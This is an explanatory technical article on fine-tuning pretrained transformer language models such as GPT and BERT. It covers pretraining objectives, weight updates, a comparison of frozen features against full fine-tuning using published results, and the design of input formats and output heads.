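# Full-parameter fine-tuning of pretrained transformer language models, and what it changes in their weights

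## Pretrained transformers and what fine-tuning does

Fine-tuning is the further training of a neural network that has already learned something else. In language processing, the network is nearly always a transformer, an architecture that *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced for machine translation. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) calls it the standard architecture for building large language models. A developer first pretrains the transformer by training it to predict words in a very large body of unlabelled text, then trains it again on a smaller set of examples of a downstream task, such as judging whether a film review is favourable or answering a user's request. A transformer's weights are the adjustable numbers inside it. A small model has tens of millions of them, and a large one has hundreds of billions. In full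 fine-tuning, every pretrained weight may change during the second round of training.

Two models from 2018 set the pattern of pretraining a transformer and then fine-tuning it. *Improving Language Understanding by Generative Pre-Training* (Radford, Narasimhan and colleagues, 2018) introduced OpenAI's GPT, and *BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018) introduced Google's model of the same name. Both are tiny by present standards, but the larger models that followed use the same approach.

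### From a sentence to hidden states

A tokenizer first cuts a sentence such as "The bank raised its rates" into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary (BERT's has 30,000 entries). Each entry has its own learned vector, the token embedding, which is 768 numbers long in GPT and in the smaller version of BERT. The embedding of "bank" is the same whether the sentence is about loans or rivers. The model adds a second learned vector for the token's position, because the later operations would otherwise ignore word order. BERT adds a third, which marks whether the token belongs to the first or second of two passages.

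The sum of these vectors enters the first of 12 layers. Each layer begins with attention, the step that moves information between positions. The layer multiplies every token's vector by three learned matrices to get a query, a key and a value. The dot product of the query for "bank" with another token's key gives a score for that token, and the softmax function turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1. The result for "bank" is the sum of the tokens' values, each multiplied by its weight. The whole operation is softmax(QKᵀ/√d)V, where Q, K and V are the queries, keys and values stacked into matrices, and d is the length of a key. GPT and the smaller BERT run 12 of these computations, called heads, in parallel in every layer, each with its own matrices.

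A feed-forward step follows attention and processes each position separately. It expands the vector from 768 numbers to 3,072, applies a simple nonlinear function and shrinks the result back to 768. Both steps add their output to their input instead of replacing it. After the last layer, the vector at "bank" is a hidden state that depends on the surrounding words as well as on "bank" itself.

Most of the weights in the smaller BERT are in its twelve layers. In each layer, attention uses four 768 × 768 matrices (the fourth recombines the heads), or roughly 2.4 million weights, and the feed-forward step uses another 4.7 million. The twelve layers therefore hold about 85 million weights. The embedding table, with 30,000 rows of 768, adds about 23 million. Together, these make up nearly all of the 110 million parameters that Devlin and colleagues report.

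### Two ways to pretrain

GPT learns by predicting the next token. Given "The bank raised its", the network assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and training raises the probability of the token that actually came next, "rates". Training maximises the sum of log P(uᵢ | uᵢ₋ₖ, …, uᵢ₋₁) over all tokens uᵢ of the corpus, where k is the number of earlier tokens in view. Every position in the text provides a training example of this kind. To prevent attention from reading the answer, the model sets the scores of all later tokens to minus infinity, which softmax turns into proportions of zero. As a result, GPT's hidden state at "bank" can draw only on "The" and "bank", and not on the later word that shows which sort of bank is meant.

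BERT's attention runs in both directions, which would make next-token prediction trivial because the answer could reach the prediction through the layers. Devlin and colleagues instead chose 15% of the tokens at random and trained the network to recover them. If "bank" is hidden in "The bank raised its rates", the network must predict it from the words on both sides. The special token that marks a gap never appears in downstream tasks, so it replaces only 80% of the chosen tokens. A random token replaces another 10%, and the last 10% stay unchanged. BERT also learned to tell whether one passage followed another, a task that its 2019 successor RoBERTa dropped.

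Models with BERT's two-way attention are usually called encoders, and those with GPT's one-way attention decoders. Devlin and colleagues made the smaller BERT the same size as GPT to compare the two, and after fine-tuning it averaged 79.6 against GPT's 75.1 on GLUE, a collection of English language-understanding tests. The comparison favours two-way context but doesn't isolate its effect, because BERT's corpus added 2.5 billion words of Wikipedia to the about 800 million words of unpublished books that GPT had learned from.

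### Training from pretrained weights instead of random ones

Write θ for all the weights together. Training needs a loss, a number that grows as the model's outputs get worse. For a classifier it is usually the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct label, so a probability of 0.9 costs 0.11 and a probability of 0.1 costs 2.3. The gradient holds one number per weight: how fast the loss would rise if that weight grew slightly. Gradient descent moves every weight a little way in the opposite direction,

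θ ← θ − η∇L(θ),

where L is the loss, ∇L its gradient and η the learning rate, which sets the length of the step. In practice each step uses a small batch of examples (32 in BERT's GLUE runs), and one pass through the whole dataset is an epoch.

Pretraining starts from random weights, while fine-tuning starts from θ₀, the weights that pretraining produced. *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) defines full fine-tuning as initialising the model at its pretrained weights, then repeatedly following the gradient of the new objective. The new dataset is usually small. BERT's GLUE tasks had between 2,500 and 392,000 labelled examples, and fine-tuning on any of them took at most an hour on a single Cloud TPU, Google's AI processor. A classification task also needs a small output head on top of the network, which for three labels adds 2,304 weights to the existing 110 million.

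When Radford and colleagues trained the same network on the same tasks from random weights instead of pretrained ones, its average score fell from 74.7 to 59.9. The average mixes accuracies with correlations, so the size of the gap means little, but pretraining helped on all eight tasks. It helped much more on some tasks than on others. Pretraining raised the score from 30.9 to 82.0 on a sentence-similarity test with 5,700 training examples, but only from 75.7 to 81.8 on MultiNLI, which has 392,000 training examples and in which the model predicts whether one sentence follows from another.

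Pretraining does not always help most where labels are scarce. On RTE, an inference task with only 2,490 examples, GPT scored 53.8 without pretraining and 56.0 with it, neither far above guessing. The larger BERT model reached 70.1. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) estimates that fine-tuning typically needs a few thousand labelled examples. That is a fair rule of thumb for encoders, though some tasks of that size remain hard, as RTE was for GPT.

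Most fine-tuning uses Adam, a refinement of gradient descent that Kingma and Ba proposed in *Adam* (2014). *Gradient Descent Algorithm Survey* (2025) still counts it among the most common optimizers. For every weight, Adam keeps a running average of the gradient and another of its square, and divides the first by the square root of the second. The gradient's scale cancels out, so a weight moves by about the full learning rate at each step if its gradient keeps the same sign, and hardly moves if the sign keeps flipping.

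Kingma and Ba point out that the learning rate roughly caps the size of each Adam step, which gives a crude limit on how much fine-tuning can change any one weight. Three epochs over 2,500 examples in batches of 32 take about 235 steps. At a learning rate of 0.00005, the highest that Devlin and colleagues tried on GLUE, a weight could change by about 0.012 if every step moved it in the same direction.

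The distance actually travelled is the weight update. For any matrix W in the network,

ΔW = W(fine-tuned) − W(pretrained).

ΔW has the same shape as W, and each entry is the signed change in one weight. For a single step of plain gradient descent, *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (2024) gives ΔW = −η(∂L/∂Y)Xᵀ, where X holds the inputs to the matrix and Y its outputs. The change in a weight therefore depends on how active its input was and how strongly the loss depended on its output. Over many steps, ΔW is the sum of the individual updates, and Adam's rescaling makes the formula inexact. The output head has no ΔW in this sense because it has no pretrained version to subtract.

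Full fine-tuning produces a ΔW for every matrix, so each task needs its own complete copy of the model. Hu and colleagues report that one copy of GPT-3, with 175 billion weights, takes up 350 gigabytes, so a hundred adapted versions would take up 35 terabytes. Their method, LoRA, freezes W and learns ΔW as the product of two much thinner matrices.

### Full fine-tuning today

Encoders are still used alongside chatbots. In *UltraBERT*, Park, Lee and Kang (2026) describe them as the backbone of systems that retrieve documents for chatbots and of filters that select pretraining text. They also say that fine-tuned encoders have often matched much larger decoders on well-defined tasks with a fraction of the resources. The best evidence for choosing between encoders and decoders is Ettin, a comparison that *NeoMME* (2026) summarises. It used encoders and decoders with the same shape, data order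 and training recipe, and found that encoders were better at classification and retrieval while decoders were better at generating text.

Pretrained encoders have become much better starting points for fine-tuning since 2018. When Park and colleagues fine-tuned a range of encoders on the same benchmarks, the original small BERT averaged 84.7 on GLUE, while their own 152-million-parameter model averaged 89.5. Scores after fine-tuning stopped rising once pretraining had covered one to two trillion tokens, even though the pretraining loss kept falling, so an encoder that is better at guessing hidden words is not always a better starting point. The fine-tuning recipe has barely changed. *Dynamically Acquiring Text Content to Enable the Classification of Lesser-known Entities* (2026) fine-tuned BERT and two of its successors for three epochs with AdamW, a variant of Adam, at a learning rate that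 Devlin and colleagues had used.

Decoders go through a longer process. A freshly pretrained decoder, or base model, continues whatever text it receives, so it may not answer a question. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026), a report on a model for Indian languages, describes its base model as fluent but not yet a helpful assistant. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains on inputs paired with the desired outputs, taught the model to follow requests, keep up a conversation and call external tools.

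*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents the whole sequence for an open family of models from the Allen Institute for AI. The team pretrained a base model on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, then applied SFT, followed by direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on pairs of a better and a worse answer. The last stage was reinforcement learning, in which the model generates answers and training favours those that score well, for example by passing a program's check. For the 32-billion-parameter version, base training took about 47 days on a cluster of up to 1,024 processors. The three later stages, together known as post-training, took about nine days, including repeated runs to find good settings.

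The imbalance in data is even greater. *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (Liu, Ranjan and colleagues, 2026) describes a 16-billion-parameter model pretrained on 7.1 trillion tokens. The main phase of SFT then used about 2.9 million examples, DPO used 150,000 pairs, and reinforcement learning started from 29,800 prompts. DPO and reinforcement learning also used far smaller learning rates than pretraining. Developers of the leading commercial models do not publish such details, so most of the evidence about how post-training works comes from open reports.

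Both groups also released the model's weights after each major stage, so anyone can subtract one set from the next to obtain ΔW for SFT alone or for DPO alone. *Represented but misread* (2026) relies on such stage-by-stage releases, from Olmo 3 and two other open model families, to trace how post-training alters a model's internal workings.

Such comparisons matter because further training can change more than its designers want. Before SFT, Liu and colleagues trained their model on long documents to extend its input from about 4,000 tokens to 64,000. This worked, but the model's score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, dropped from 77.1 to 62.8. Training on another 20 billion tokens, rich in mathematics and code, raised the score to 81.5 but reversed part of the gain on long inputs. A developer who fine-tunes a model therefore has to decide what to transfer and how to train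 it, then find out what the training changed, both in the weights and in everything the model could do before.

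## Choosing between word embeddings, frozen features and the whole network

A developer must decide which weights start from pretraining and which start from random numbers, and separately, which weights to update using the labelled examples. The developer can load a pretrained network and leave it unchanged, load it and train every weight (full fine-tuning), or load only the embedding table and train everything above it from scratch.

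### Word vectors

Before 2018 most developers transferred only word vectors. *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space* (Mikolov, Corrado and colleagues, 2013) introduced two fast ways of learning them, known as word2vec. The continuous bag-of-words model predicts a word from the average of the vectors of the four words before it and the four after it. The skip-gram model uses one word to predict the words around it. Neither model has a hidden layer, so learning good vectors from 1.6 billion words took less than a day.

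Pennington, Socher and Manning (2014), in *GloVe*, started from counts. Their method counts how often each word j occurs near each word i in the whole corpus, a number Xᵢⱼ, and fits the vectors so that

wᵢ · w̃ⱼ + bᵢ + b̃ⱼ ≈ log Xᵢⱼ,

where wᵢ is the vector for word i, w̃ⱼ is a second vector for word j in its role as a neighbour, and the b terms are one adjustable number per word. The motivation lies in ratios of these counts. In a corpus of six billion tokens, "solid" was 8.9 times as likely to appear near "ice" as near "steam", "gas" was about 12 times less likely, and "water" was about equally likely near both. Vectors that reproduce such ratios contain a good deal of information about what words mean. Word2vec vectors do too: subtracting the vector for "big" from the one for "biggest" and adding "small" gives a point whose nearest word is "smallest".

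But each word has one vector, whatever sentence it appears in, just as "bank" does in BERT's embedding table. The vectors also contain nothing about how words combine. Mikolov, Sutskever and colleagues called indifference to word order an inherent limitation in a follow-up paper, *Distributed Representations of Words and Phrases and their Compositionality* (2013). They also pointed out that the meanings of "Air" and "Canada" don't easily combine into the meaning of "Air Canada".

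In the smaller BERT, the word embedding table holds about 23 million of the 110 million weights, or 21%. A developer who transferred only this table would start the 85 million weights in the layers from random numbers. These weights determine which words attend to which and how their vectors combine, so the network would have to learn to process sentences, as well as do the task, from a few thousand labelled examples. The 21% figure overstates the table's contribution to any one sentence, because a ten-token sentence uses at most ten rows of the table, or 7,680 numbers, but all 85 million weights in the layers.

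### Frozen features

Peters, Neumann and colleagues (2018), in *Deep contextualized word representations*, transferred the layers as well. Their system, ELMo, uses LSTMs, an older kind of network that processes a text one word at a time and carries a running state from each word to the next. One two-layer LSTM learned to predict the next word from the left, and another learned to predict the previous word from the right, on about 30 million sentences. The team then froze both and computed, for the word at position k,

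ELMoₖ = γ Σⱼ sⱼhₖ,ⱼ,

where hₖ,ⱼ is the hidden state in layer j, the sⱼ are positive weights that add up to 1, and γ scales the result. Each task learns its own γ and sⱼ. The resulting vector joins the ordinary word vector at the input of a separate network, which the labelled data trains from scratch.

ELMo has layer weights because its layers hold different information. The lower layer was slightly better for identifying parts of speech, and the upper layer was better for distinguishing word senses. GloVe's nearest neighbours for "play" include "players", "game" and "football". ELMo's hidden state for "play" in a sentence about Broadway was closest to its state for the word in another sentence about actors, while the state for a baseball player's "spectacular play" was closest to that for another sporting use.

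Peters and colleagues added these features to a strong existing model for each of six tasks, and all six improved. On SQuAD, where the system finds the answer to a question in a Wikipedia passage, F1 (a score that penalises both missed and spurious answers) rose from 81.1 to 85.8. On SNLI, an inference task with about 550,000 training pairs, accuracy rose only from 88.0 to 88.7. The existing models already had word vectors, so the gains measure what the pretrained layers add to them. The features also reduce the need for labelled data. On a task of identifying who did what to whom, a model with ELMo trained on 1% of the training set did about as well as a model without ELMo trained on 10%.

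For most tasks, the team updated the pretrained weights before freezing them, by training the language model for one epoch on the task's text without its labels. This raised development accuracy on SNLI from 88.9 to 89.5 and made almost no difference on sentiment analysis.

### Training every layer

Howard and Ruder (2018), in *Universal Language Model Fine-tuning for Text Classification*, objected to fixed features because the main model for each task still starts from random weights. Their method, ULMFiT, pretrains a three-layer LSTM on 103 million words of Wikipedia, trains it further as a language model on the task's text, then adds a small classifier and trains all the layers on the labels. GPT and BERT used the same approach with transformers, but without the further language-model training on the task's text before the classifier is added.

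| What the developer transfers | Starts from pretraining | Trained on the labelled data | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word vectors | The embedding table | All the layers above it, and sometimes the vectors too | word2vec, GloVe |
| Frozen contextual features | The embeddings and all layers | Only a new network or output head on top | ELMo |
| The whole network | The embeddings and all layers | Every pretrained weight, plus a small output head | ULMFiT, GPT, BERT |

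Howard and Ruder also tried training only the last layer of the pretrained network. On TREC-6, a set of 5,500 questions to classify by type, the error rate was 13.4% when training started from random weights, 16.1% when only the last layer was trained, 6.9% with ordinary training of all layers, and 5.7% with their own more careful schedule. Training only the last layer was also worse than using no pretraining on a news dataset, but on IMDb film reviews it was slightly better than ordinary full fine-tuning, with an error of 6.5% against 6.9%. They attribute the poor results to underfitting, since training only the last layer never brought the error on the training examples down to zero.

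### What the layers add, and what training them adds

GPT's average score drops without pretraining, which shows that pretraining matters. But that experiment removed the pretrained embeddings and layers together, so it doesn't show which part helps. In another experiment, Radford and colleagues transferred the embeddings and a varying number of layers, then tested the model on MultiNLI and on RACE, a set of reading questions from school exams. The embeddings alone helped, and each additional layer helped further, up to 9% on MultiNLI with all twelve. Pretrained weights throughout the network are therefore useful, at least for these two tasks. The team appears to have trained all the weights afterwards, so the experiment varies only their starting values.

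Devlin and colleagues tested the other choice, whether to train the transferred weights. The task was to find names of people, places and organisations in news articles (CoNLL-2003). The scores below are F1 on the development set, averaged over five runs. The frozen versions fed the smaller BERT's vectors into a new two-layer BiLSTM, a pair of LSTMs that run in opposite directions.

| What the new layers received | F1 |
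|---|---|
| Frozen embeddings | 91.0 |
| Frozen last layer | 94.9 |
| Frozen second-to-last layer | 95.6 |
| Frozen last four layers, side by side | 96.1 |
| Full fine-tuning, with a simple output layer | 96.4 |

Embeddings alone do quite well here, partly because many names are recognisable out of context and partly because the BiLSTM can learn some context from the labels. Full fine-tuning scores 5.4 points higher than embeddings alone, but frozen layers recover 5.1 of those points, so training BERT's own weights adds only 0.3. The comparison favours freezing, however, because by a rough count a BiLSTM of this size has at least 14 million weights when it takes in four layers, while the output layer in the fine-tuned version needs only a few thousand. The task also requires a label for each word, which suits a model that has learned to predict individual words.

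Peters, Ruder and Smith (2019), in *To Tune or Not to Tune?*, extended the comparison to seven datasets. They gave the frozen models a substantial task-specific network and a learned mix of all layers. Most of the scores for fine-tuned BERT come from Devlin and colleagues. The measures differ between tasks, but higher is better on every task.

| Task | BERT frozen | BERT fine-tuned | ELMo frozen | ELMo fine-tuned |
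|---|---|---|---|---|
| Named entities (CoNLL-2003) | 92.2 | 92.4 | 91.7 | 91.9 |
| Sentiment (SST-2) | 93.0 | 93.5 | 91.8 | 91.2 |
| Inference (MultiNLI) | 84.6 | 84.6 | 79.6 | 76.4 |
| Inference (SICK-E) | 84.8 | 85.8 | 86.3 | 83.3 |
| Similarity (SICK-R) | 86.4 | 88.7 | 86.1 | 83.3 |
| Similarity (STS-B) | 82.9 | 87.1 | 75.9 | 75.5 |
| Paraphrase (MRPC) | 78.1 | 84.8 | 76.0 | 74.7 |

For single texts, choosing between frozen features and fine-tuning made little difference. For pairs of sentences, fine-tuning generally helped BERT and hurt ELMo. Peters, Ruder and Smith attribute this to how closely the task matches pretraining. BERT was pretrained to judge whether one passage followed another, which resembles judging whether two sentences mean the same. They also acknowledge that BERT's transformer can compare words across two sentences in every layer, which ELMo's LSTM cannot do. When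 they removed an added step that let fine-tuned ELMo compare the sentences, its development score on STS-B fell from 80.2 to 38.5. The subject matter of the text seemed less important. Across five genres of MultiNLI, from fiction to telephone calls, they found no significant link between a genre's distance from BERT's pretraining text and the benefit of fine-tuning.

Dataset size may also explain BERT's results. Fine-tuning gained 6.7 points on MRPC, which has about 3,500 training examples, and 4.2 on STS-B, which has 5,700. It gained only 0.5 on SST-2, which has 67,000, and nothing on MultiNLI, which has 392,000. The frozen models need more labels because they include a large new network that starts from random weights, whereas fine-tuned BERT has almost nothing to learn from scratch. Seven datasets are too few to separate this effect from that of similarity to the pretraining task, and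 ELMo doesn't follow the same pattern. But similarity doesn't easily explain the MultiNLI result, because that dataset also consists of sentence pairs and fine-tuning gained nothing on it.

### Recent comparisons

Studies from 2026 give very different estimates of what freezing costs, mainly because they put very different things on top of the frozen network.

The largest gaps between full fine-tuning and frozen features come from linear probing. In *Separating Representation from Reconstruction Enables Scalable Text Encoders*, Dervishi, Videau and LeCun (2026) averaged the last layer's hidden states over all tokens and fitted a linear classifier to the result. Their modern version of BERT, with 239 million parameters, averaged 86.4 on GLUE after full fine-tuning and 67.4 with the linear probe. DeBERTaV3, a stronger encoder, dropped from 91.4 to 81.3. NeoBERT, a 2025 encoder that used far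 more pretraining computation than their BERT, scored higher than it after fine-tuning (88.8) but much lower when frozen (58.7). A developer who chooses an encoder by its fine-tuned scores may therefore choose one that performs poorly when frozen.

The 19-point gap is weaker evidence about what the frozen network contains than it seems. On MultiNLI the linear probe reached 58.6, while in the 2019 comparison the smaller original BERT, also frozen, reached 84.6 with a larger network on top. A linear classifier cannot compare two sentences word by word once averaging has merged them into one vector. Dervishi and colleagues also fitted their probes on at most 10,000 examples per task, a small part of MultiNLI. They acknowledge that averaging accounts for some of the gap and expect a more elaborate way of reading the features to narrow it.

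More surprisingly, Dervishi and colleagues found that BERT models with more than 500 million parameters gave worse frozen features than one a tenth as large, although they improved with size after full fine-tuning. They conjecture that the last layers of a larger model specialise in reconstructing hidden words and so provide fewer general features. Consistent with this, moving the probe three layers down from the top of the 239-million-parameter model raised the score from 67.4 to 70.2, and the last layer also performed weakly in BERT's named-entity experiment. But the larger BERTs also had unstable pretraining runs with sudden jumps in the loss, which may explain part of the decline.

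CrossBERT tests this idea with an encoder that leaves the prediction of hidden words to a separate small network. It matched BERT on GLUE after full fine-tuning (86.6) and reached 73.8 with the linear probe. On MTEB, a benchmark that includes search, clustering and sentence similarity, CrossBERT scored 54.1 when the whole network was trained and 53.6 when only a small attention module was trained on top of the frozen encoder. The BERT baseline dropped from 53.9 to 42.1. How much a model loses by freezing therefore depends partly on how it was pretrained.

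In *Fine-Tuning Without Gradients?*, Uddin, Farazi and colleagues (2026) tried to extract as much as possible from a frozen network. They used RoBERTa-large, a 24-layer encoder from 2019, on 17 classification datasets. Their method places each text inside several short templates, such as the text followed by "It was" and a gap, and records the hidden states from the top 12 layers. It then fits a range of classifiers by direct calculation, without gradient descent, and uses held-out labelled examples to choose among them or average them. The scores below are average accuracies with 512 training labels. Every method also had about a thousand labelled examples for choosing its settings.

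| Method | 11 development datasets | 6 held-out datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe on the last layer | 87.2 | 63.0 |
| Linear probe on one template | 90.1 | 68.8 |
| Linear probe on 16 templates and 12 layers | 92.5 | 67.4 |
| Their full method, also frozen | 93.8 | 70.7 |
| Full fine-tuning | 93.2 | 70.2 |

The held-out datasets are the fairer test, because the team had developed the method while looking at results on the other eleven. With 8,192 labels, full fine-tuning moved slightly ahead on them, 74.3 to 73.9. Six datasets are too few to settle such small differences, and none of the planned statistical tests on them succeeded. Still, a frozen encoder from 2019 came within about half a point of full fine-tuning on average, while a linear probe on the same encoder was five to seven points behind. Most of the apparent disadvantage of freezing in these tasks therefore came from making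 poor use of the encoder's features.

All 17 tasks classify single texts, whereas the largest gains from fine-tuning in the 2019 comparison were on sentence pairs. Fine-tuning every weight still beat the frozen method on the held-out datasets when Uddin and colleagues put the input inside one of the same templates, by 0.5 points with 512 labels and by 1.3 with 8,192. They suggest that the remaining gap reflects changes in the representation, which no classifier on frozen features can make, but they did not test this directly.

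*Parameter-Efficient Quality Estimation via Frozen Recursive Models* (2026) reports a tie between frozen and trainable vectors on a different task, predicting how people will rate a translation's quality. The system passed vectors from XLM-R, a multilingual encoder, to a small network that applies the same layers repeatedly. Freezing the vectors left 7 million trainable weights and gave a rank correlation with human judgements of 0.370. Training them too raised the count to 262 million and gave a correlation of 0.369. The extra 255 million weights roughly match the number in the embedding table of the larger XLM-R, so the vectors were probably word embeddings rather than hidden states. The tie disappeared when a standard eight-layer transformer replaced the small network. Freezing then lowered the correlation from 0.336 to 0.290.

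### What freezing saves

Devlin and colleagues gave two practical reasons for keeping features frozen. Some tasks do not fit easily into a transformer encoder, and frozen features can go into any network. A developer can also run the pretrained model over the training data once, store the hidden states and then try many models on them with little compute. Full fine-tuning runs the whole network in every epoch and also calculates gradients. The gradient calculation takes about twice as much compute as the forward pass, so three epochs take roughly as much as nine forward passes over the data, and each new learning rate takes as much again. Dervishi and colleagues could run all their GLUE probes on a 250-million-parameter model in under five minutes on one H100 processor.

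The case for freezing is even stronger for storage. Fully fine-tuning a separate copy of the smaller BERT for each of a hundred tasks means storing 11 billion weights. One frozen copy with a hundred three-label linear heads needs about 110 million in total, and tasks that use the same text can share a single pass through the network. The saving is smaller when each task needs a larger model on top of the frozen one. A hundred BiLSTMs like the one in BERT's named-entity experiment would add at least 1.4 billion weights. The method of Uddin and colleagues needs 17 passes through the encoder for each prediction, and because its templates are task-specific, other tasks can share little of that work. On SST-2, it also took 2.3 to 4.8 times as long to adapt as the trained alternatives. Developers can also freeze only some of the layers, or use LoRA and store a small update for each task.

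For a developer with one task and a few thousand labels, these savings are often small, since fine-tuning a model of BERT's size takes an hour or less. A frozen baseline is still worth running first if it uses several layers and, for sentence pairs, compares the two sentences. If it is nearly accurate enough for the task, training the whole network may not be worth keeping a separate copy of the model, though accuracy on unfamiliar data can also affect the choice. The case for full fine-tuning is strongest for sentence-pair tasks with few labels, where BERT gained most in 2019.

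The decision also determines how much the developer has to build. Peters, Ruder and Smith advise adding many new weights to a frozen model and as few as possible to a fine-tuned one. In their named-entity tests, frozen ELMo scored 91.9 with a simple labelling layer on top and 95.5 when a BiLSTM was added between the two. Fine-tuned ELMo reached 95.5 with the simple layer alone, and adding the BiLSTM lowered this to 95.2.

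## Preparing the task's input format and output head

A pretrained transformer takes one sequence of tokens and returns one hidden state per token. Few downstream tasks fit this format. Judging entailment involves two sentences and three possible labels, and a reading question comes with a passage and often a set of candidate answers. With GPT and BERT, the developer keeps the pretrained architecture, writes the task as a single sequence, and adds a small output head that turns one or more hidden states into an answer.

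### One sentence pair in two formats

For example, the premise "The bank raised its rates." and the hypothesis "Its rates went up." should be labeled entailment, because the second sentence follows from the first. The other labels are contradiction and neutral. If every word is a single token, both models receive the pair as 14 tokens.

| Position | GPT | BERT | BERT's segment |
|---|---|---|---|
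| 1 | start | CLS | A |
| 2 | The | The | A |
| 3 | bank | bank | A |
| 4 | raised | raised | A |
| 5 | its | its | A |
| 6 | rates | rates | A |
| 7 | . | . | A |
| 8 | delimiter | SEP | A |
| 9 | Its | Its | B |
| 10 | rates | rates | B |
| 11 | went | went | B |
| 12 | up | up | B |
| 13 | . | . | B |
| 14 | end | SEP | B |

GPT's start, delimiter and end tokens are new in fine-tuning. Radford and colleagues initialized their embeddings randomly, which adds 3 × 768 = 2,304 weights to learn. BERT learns its special tokens and segment vectors in pretraining, where CLS (for "classification") opens every sequence and SEP (for "separator") marks the end of each text. BERT's input at "went" is therefore the sum of three pretrained vectors, for the word, position 11 and segment B. A single text, such as a film review, takes the form CLS, text, SEP, with every token in segment A.

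The segment vectors are partly redundant. According to a comment in *Bert-TF-2.6修改-自调适配版* (2021), a programmer's port of Google's fine-tuning script to a newer version of the TensorFlow library, SEP already separates the two texts unambiguously, but the segment vectors make it easier for the model to learn which text a token belongs to.

Because the two sentences share a sequence, every layer can compare them. Devlin and colleagues contrast this with a common earlier design, which encoded the two texts separately before letting each attend to the other. In BERT, "raised" and "up" can attend to each other. GPT's attention runs one way, so only "up" can attend to "raised", and all the comparison has to happen at the hypothesis and the end token.

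The ported script limits a text pair to 128 tokens by default, including CLS and the two SEPs. If the texts are too long together, it removes tokens one at a time from the end of whichever is longer at that moment, because each token of a very short text probably matters more. A 200-token premise with a 20-token hypothesis would lose its last 95 tokens, while the hypothesis would stay whole. Sequences below the limit get padding tokens at the end, and a mask stops the other tokens from attending to them.

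### Classifying from one hidden state

GPT's classifier uses the hidden state of the last token because only that token can attend to the whole input. The start token can attend only to itself, so its hidden state is the same for every example, and a classifier that used it would give every example the same answer. In BERT, every token can attend to the whole sequence. The first token, CLS, is a convenient choice for the classifier because it has no meaning of its own and is always in the same place.

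For GPT, the probabilities of the labels are

P(y | x₁, …, xₘ) = softmax(h W_y),

where h is the last layer's hidden state at the final token xₘ, and W_y is a new matrix with one column per label. BERT's version is softmax(C Wᵀ), where C is the final hidden state at CLS and W has one row per label. The two formulas describe the same operation. Each label has its own vector of 768 numbers, the label's score is the dot product of that vector with the hidden state, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Three labels therefore need 3 × 768 = 2,304 new weights.

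The ported script draws these weights at random, with a standard deviation of 0.02. It also adds one bias per label, starting at zero, which brings the total to 2,307 parameters. The scores are small at first, so the model gives each label a probability of very roughly one third, and the loss starts near 1.1, the negative logarithm of a third. The gradient that reaches the pretrained layers at this point has passed through random weights, which may distort those layers. This distortion matters most on unfamiliar data.

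BERT's released code contains a layer that the formula leaves out. In the model file that Google (2018) published, the hidden state at CLS first goes through a "pooler", a 768 × 768 layer followed by the tanh function, which squeezes every number into the range from −1 to 1. The full calculation is

softmax(tanh(C W_p + b_p) Wᵀ + b),

where W_p and b_p belong to the pooler and b holds the label biases. The pooler has about 590,000 weights, over 250 times as many as the three-label head. A comment in the file states the assumption that this part has already been pretrained. The documentation of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models and maintains software for them, identifies the source of that training as next-sentence prediction, the task of telling whether one passage followed another.

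BERT's pooler has pretrained weights, so it isn't part of the new head, and a developer who measures the weight update should include it. RoBERTa dropped next-sentence prediction, so its pretraining doesn't train a pooler. A developer who adds one to RoBERTa adds about 590,000 random weights, along with the 2,304 in the output layer.

Pretraining also doesn't make the CLS vector a good summary of a text. Devlin and colleagues note that it is not a meaningful sentence representation without fine-tuning, and Hugging Face recommends averaging the hidden states of all the tokens instead. According to the comment in the ported script, using the first vector as a sentence vector makes sense only because the entire model is fine-tuned. Full fine-tuning can change the layers below so that the CLS vector contains the information needed for the task.

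### Similarity and multiple choice

Two sentences are equally similar whichever comes first, but GPT's one-way attention treats the two orders differently. Radford and colleagues therefore ran each pair through the network twice, once as A–delimiter–B and once as B–delimiter–A, and added the two final hidden states before the output layer:

h = h(A; B) + h(B; A).

The sum is the same whichever text comes first, so the prediction is too. This requires two passes through the network for every pair. BERT uses a single pass for the same tasks, but its segment vectors distinguish the first text from the second, so its prediction may change when the texts are swapped.

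Multiple choice also uses several sequences per example. For a document z, a question q and candidate answers a₁ to a_K, GPT builds one sequence for each answer, with the document and question first, then a delimiter, then the answer. The network processes each sequence separately. A head shared by all of them gives each final hidden state a single score, and a softmax across the candidates turns the scores into probabilities:

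P(k) = exp(w · h_k) / Σⱼ exp(w · hⱼ),

where h_k is the hidden state for answer k and w is one vector of 768 weights. Because every candidate uses the same w, the head needs no more weights for ten answers than for two, and shuffling the answers does not affect the result. However, the network has to process the document again for every candidate. The candidates also meet only in the softmax, so no layer can compare one answer's wording with another's.

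Devlin and colleagues used the same design for SWAG, a set of 113,000 examples in which the system picks the most plausible of four continuations of a sentence. Each continuation takes the place of sentence B, and its score is the dot product of w with the vector at CLS. The larger BERT reached 86.3% on the test set, compared with 78.0% for GPT. It also has about three times as many weights, so its higher score cannot be attributed entirely to the format and two-way attention.

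### Answer spans and labels for each token

Some tasks need an output at particular places in the text. In SQuAD, the answer to a question is a stretch of words in a passage. BERT receives the question as segment A and the passage as segment B. The head consists of two new vectors, S for the start of the answer and E for its end. The probability that the answer starts at token i is

Pᵢ = exp(S · Tᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(S · Tⱼ),

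where Tᵢ is the final hidden state at token i and the sum runs over the passage. The same formula with E in place of S gives the probability of each end position. Training maximises the sum of the log-probabilities of the correct start and the correct end.

Suppose that the question is "What did the bank raise?" and the passage is "The bank raised its rates." The correct start is "its" and the correct end is "rates". For prediction, BERT gives every candidate span from token i to token j the score

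S · Tᵢ + E · Tⱼ, with j ≥ i,

and returns the span with the highest score. The condition j ≥ i is necessary because the two softmaxes work independently, and the likeliest end may come before the likeliest start. A 300-token passage has 45,150 possible spans, yet the head has only 2 × 768 = 1,536 weights. A separate output for each span would be far larger and would depend on the length of the passage.

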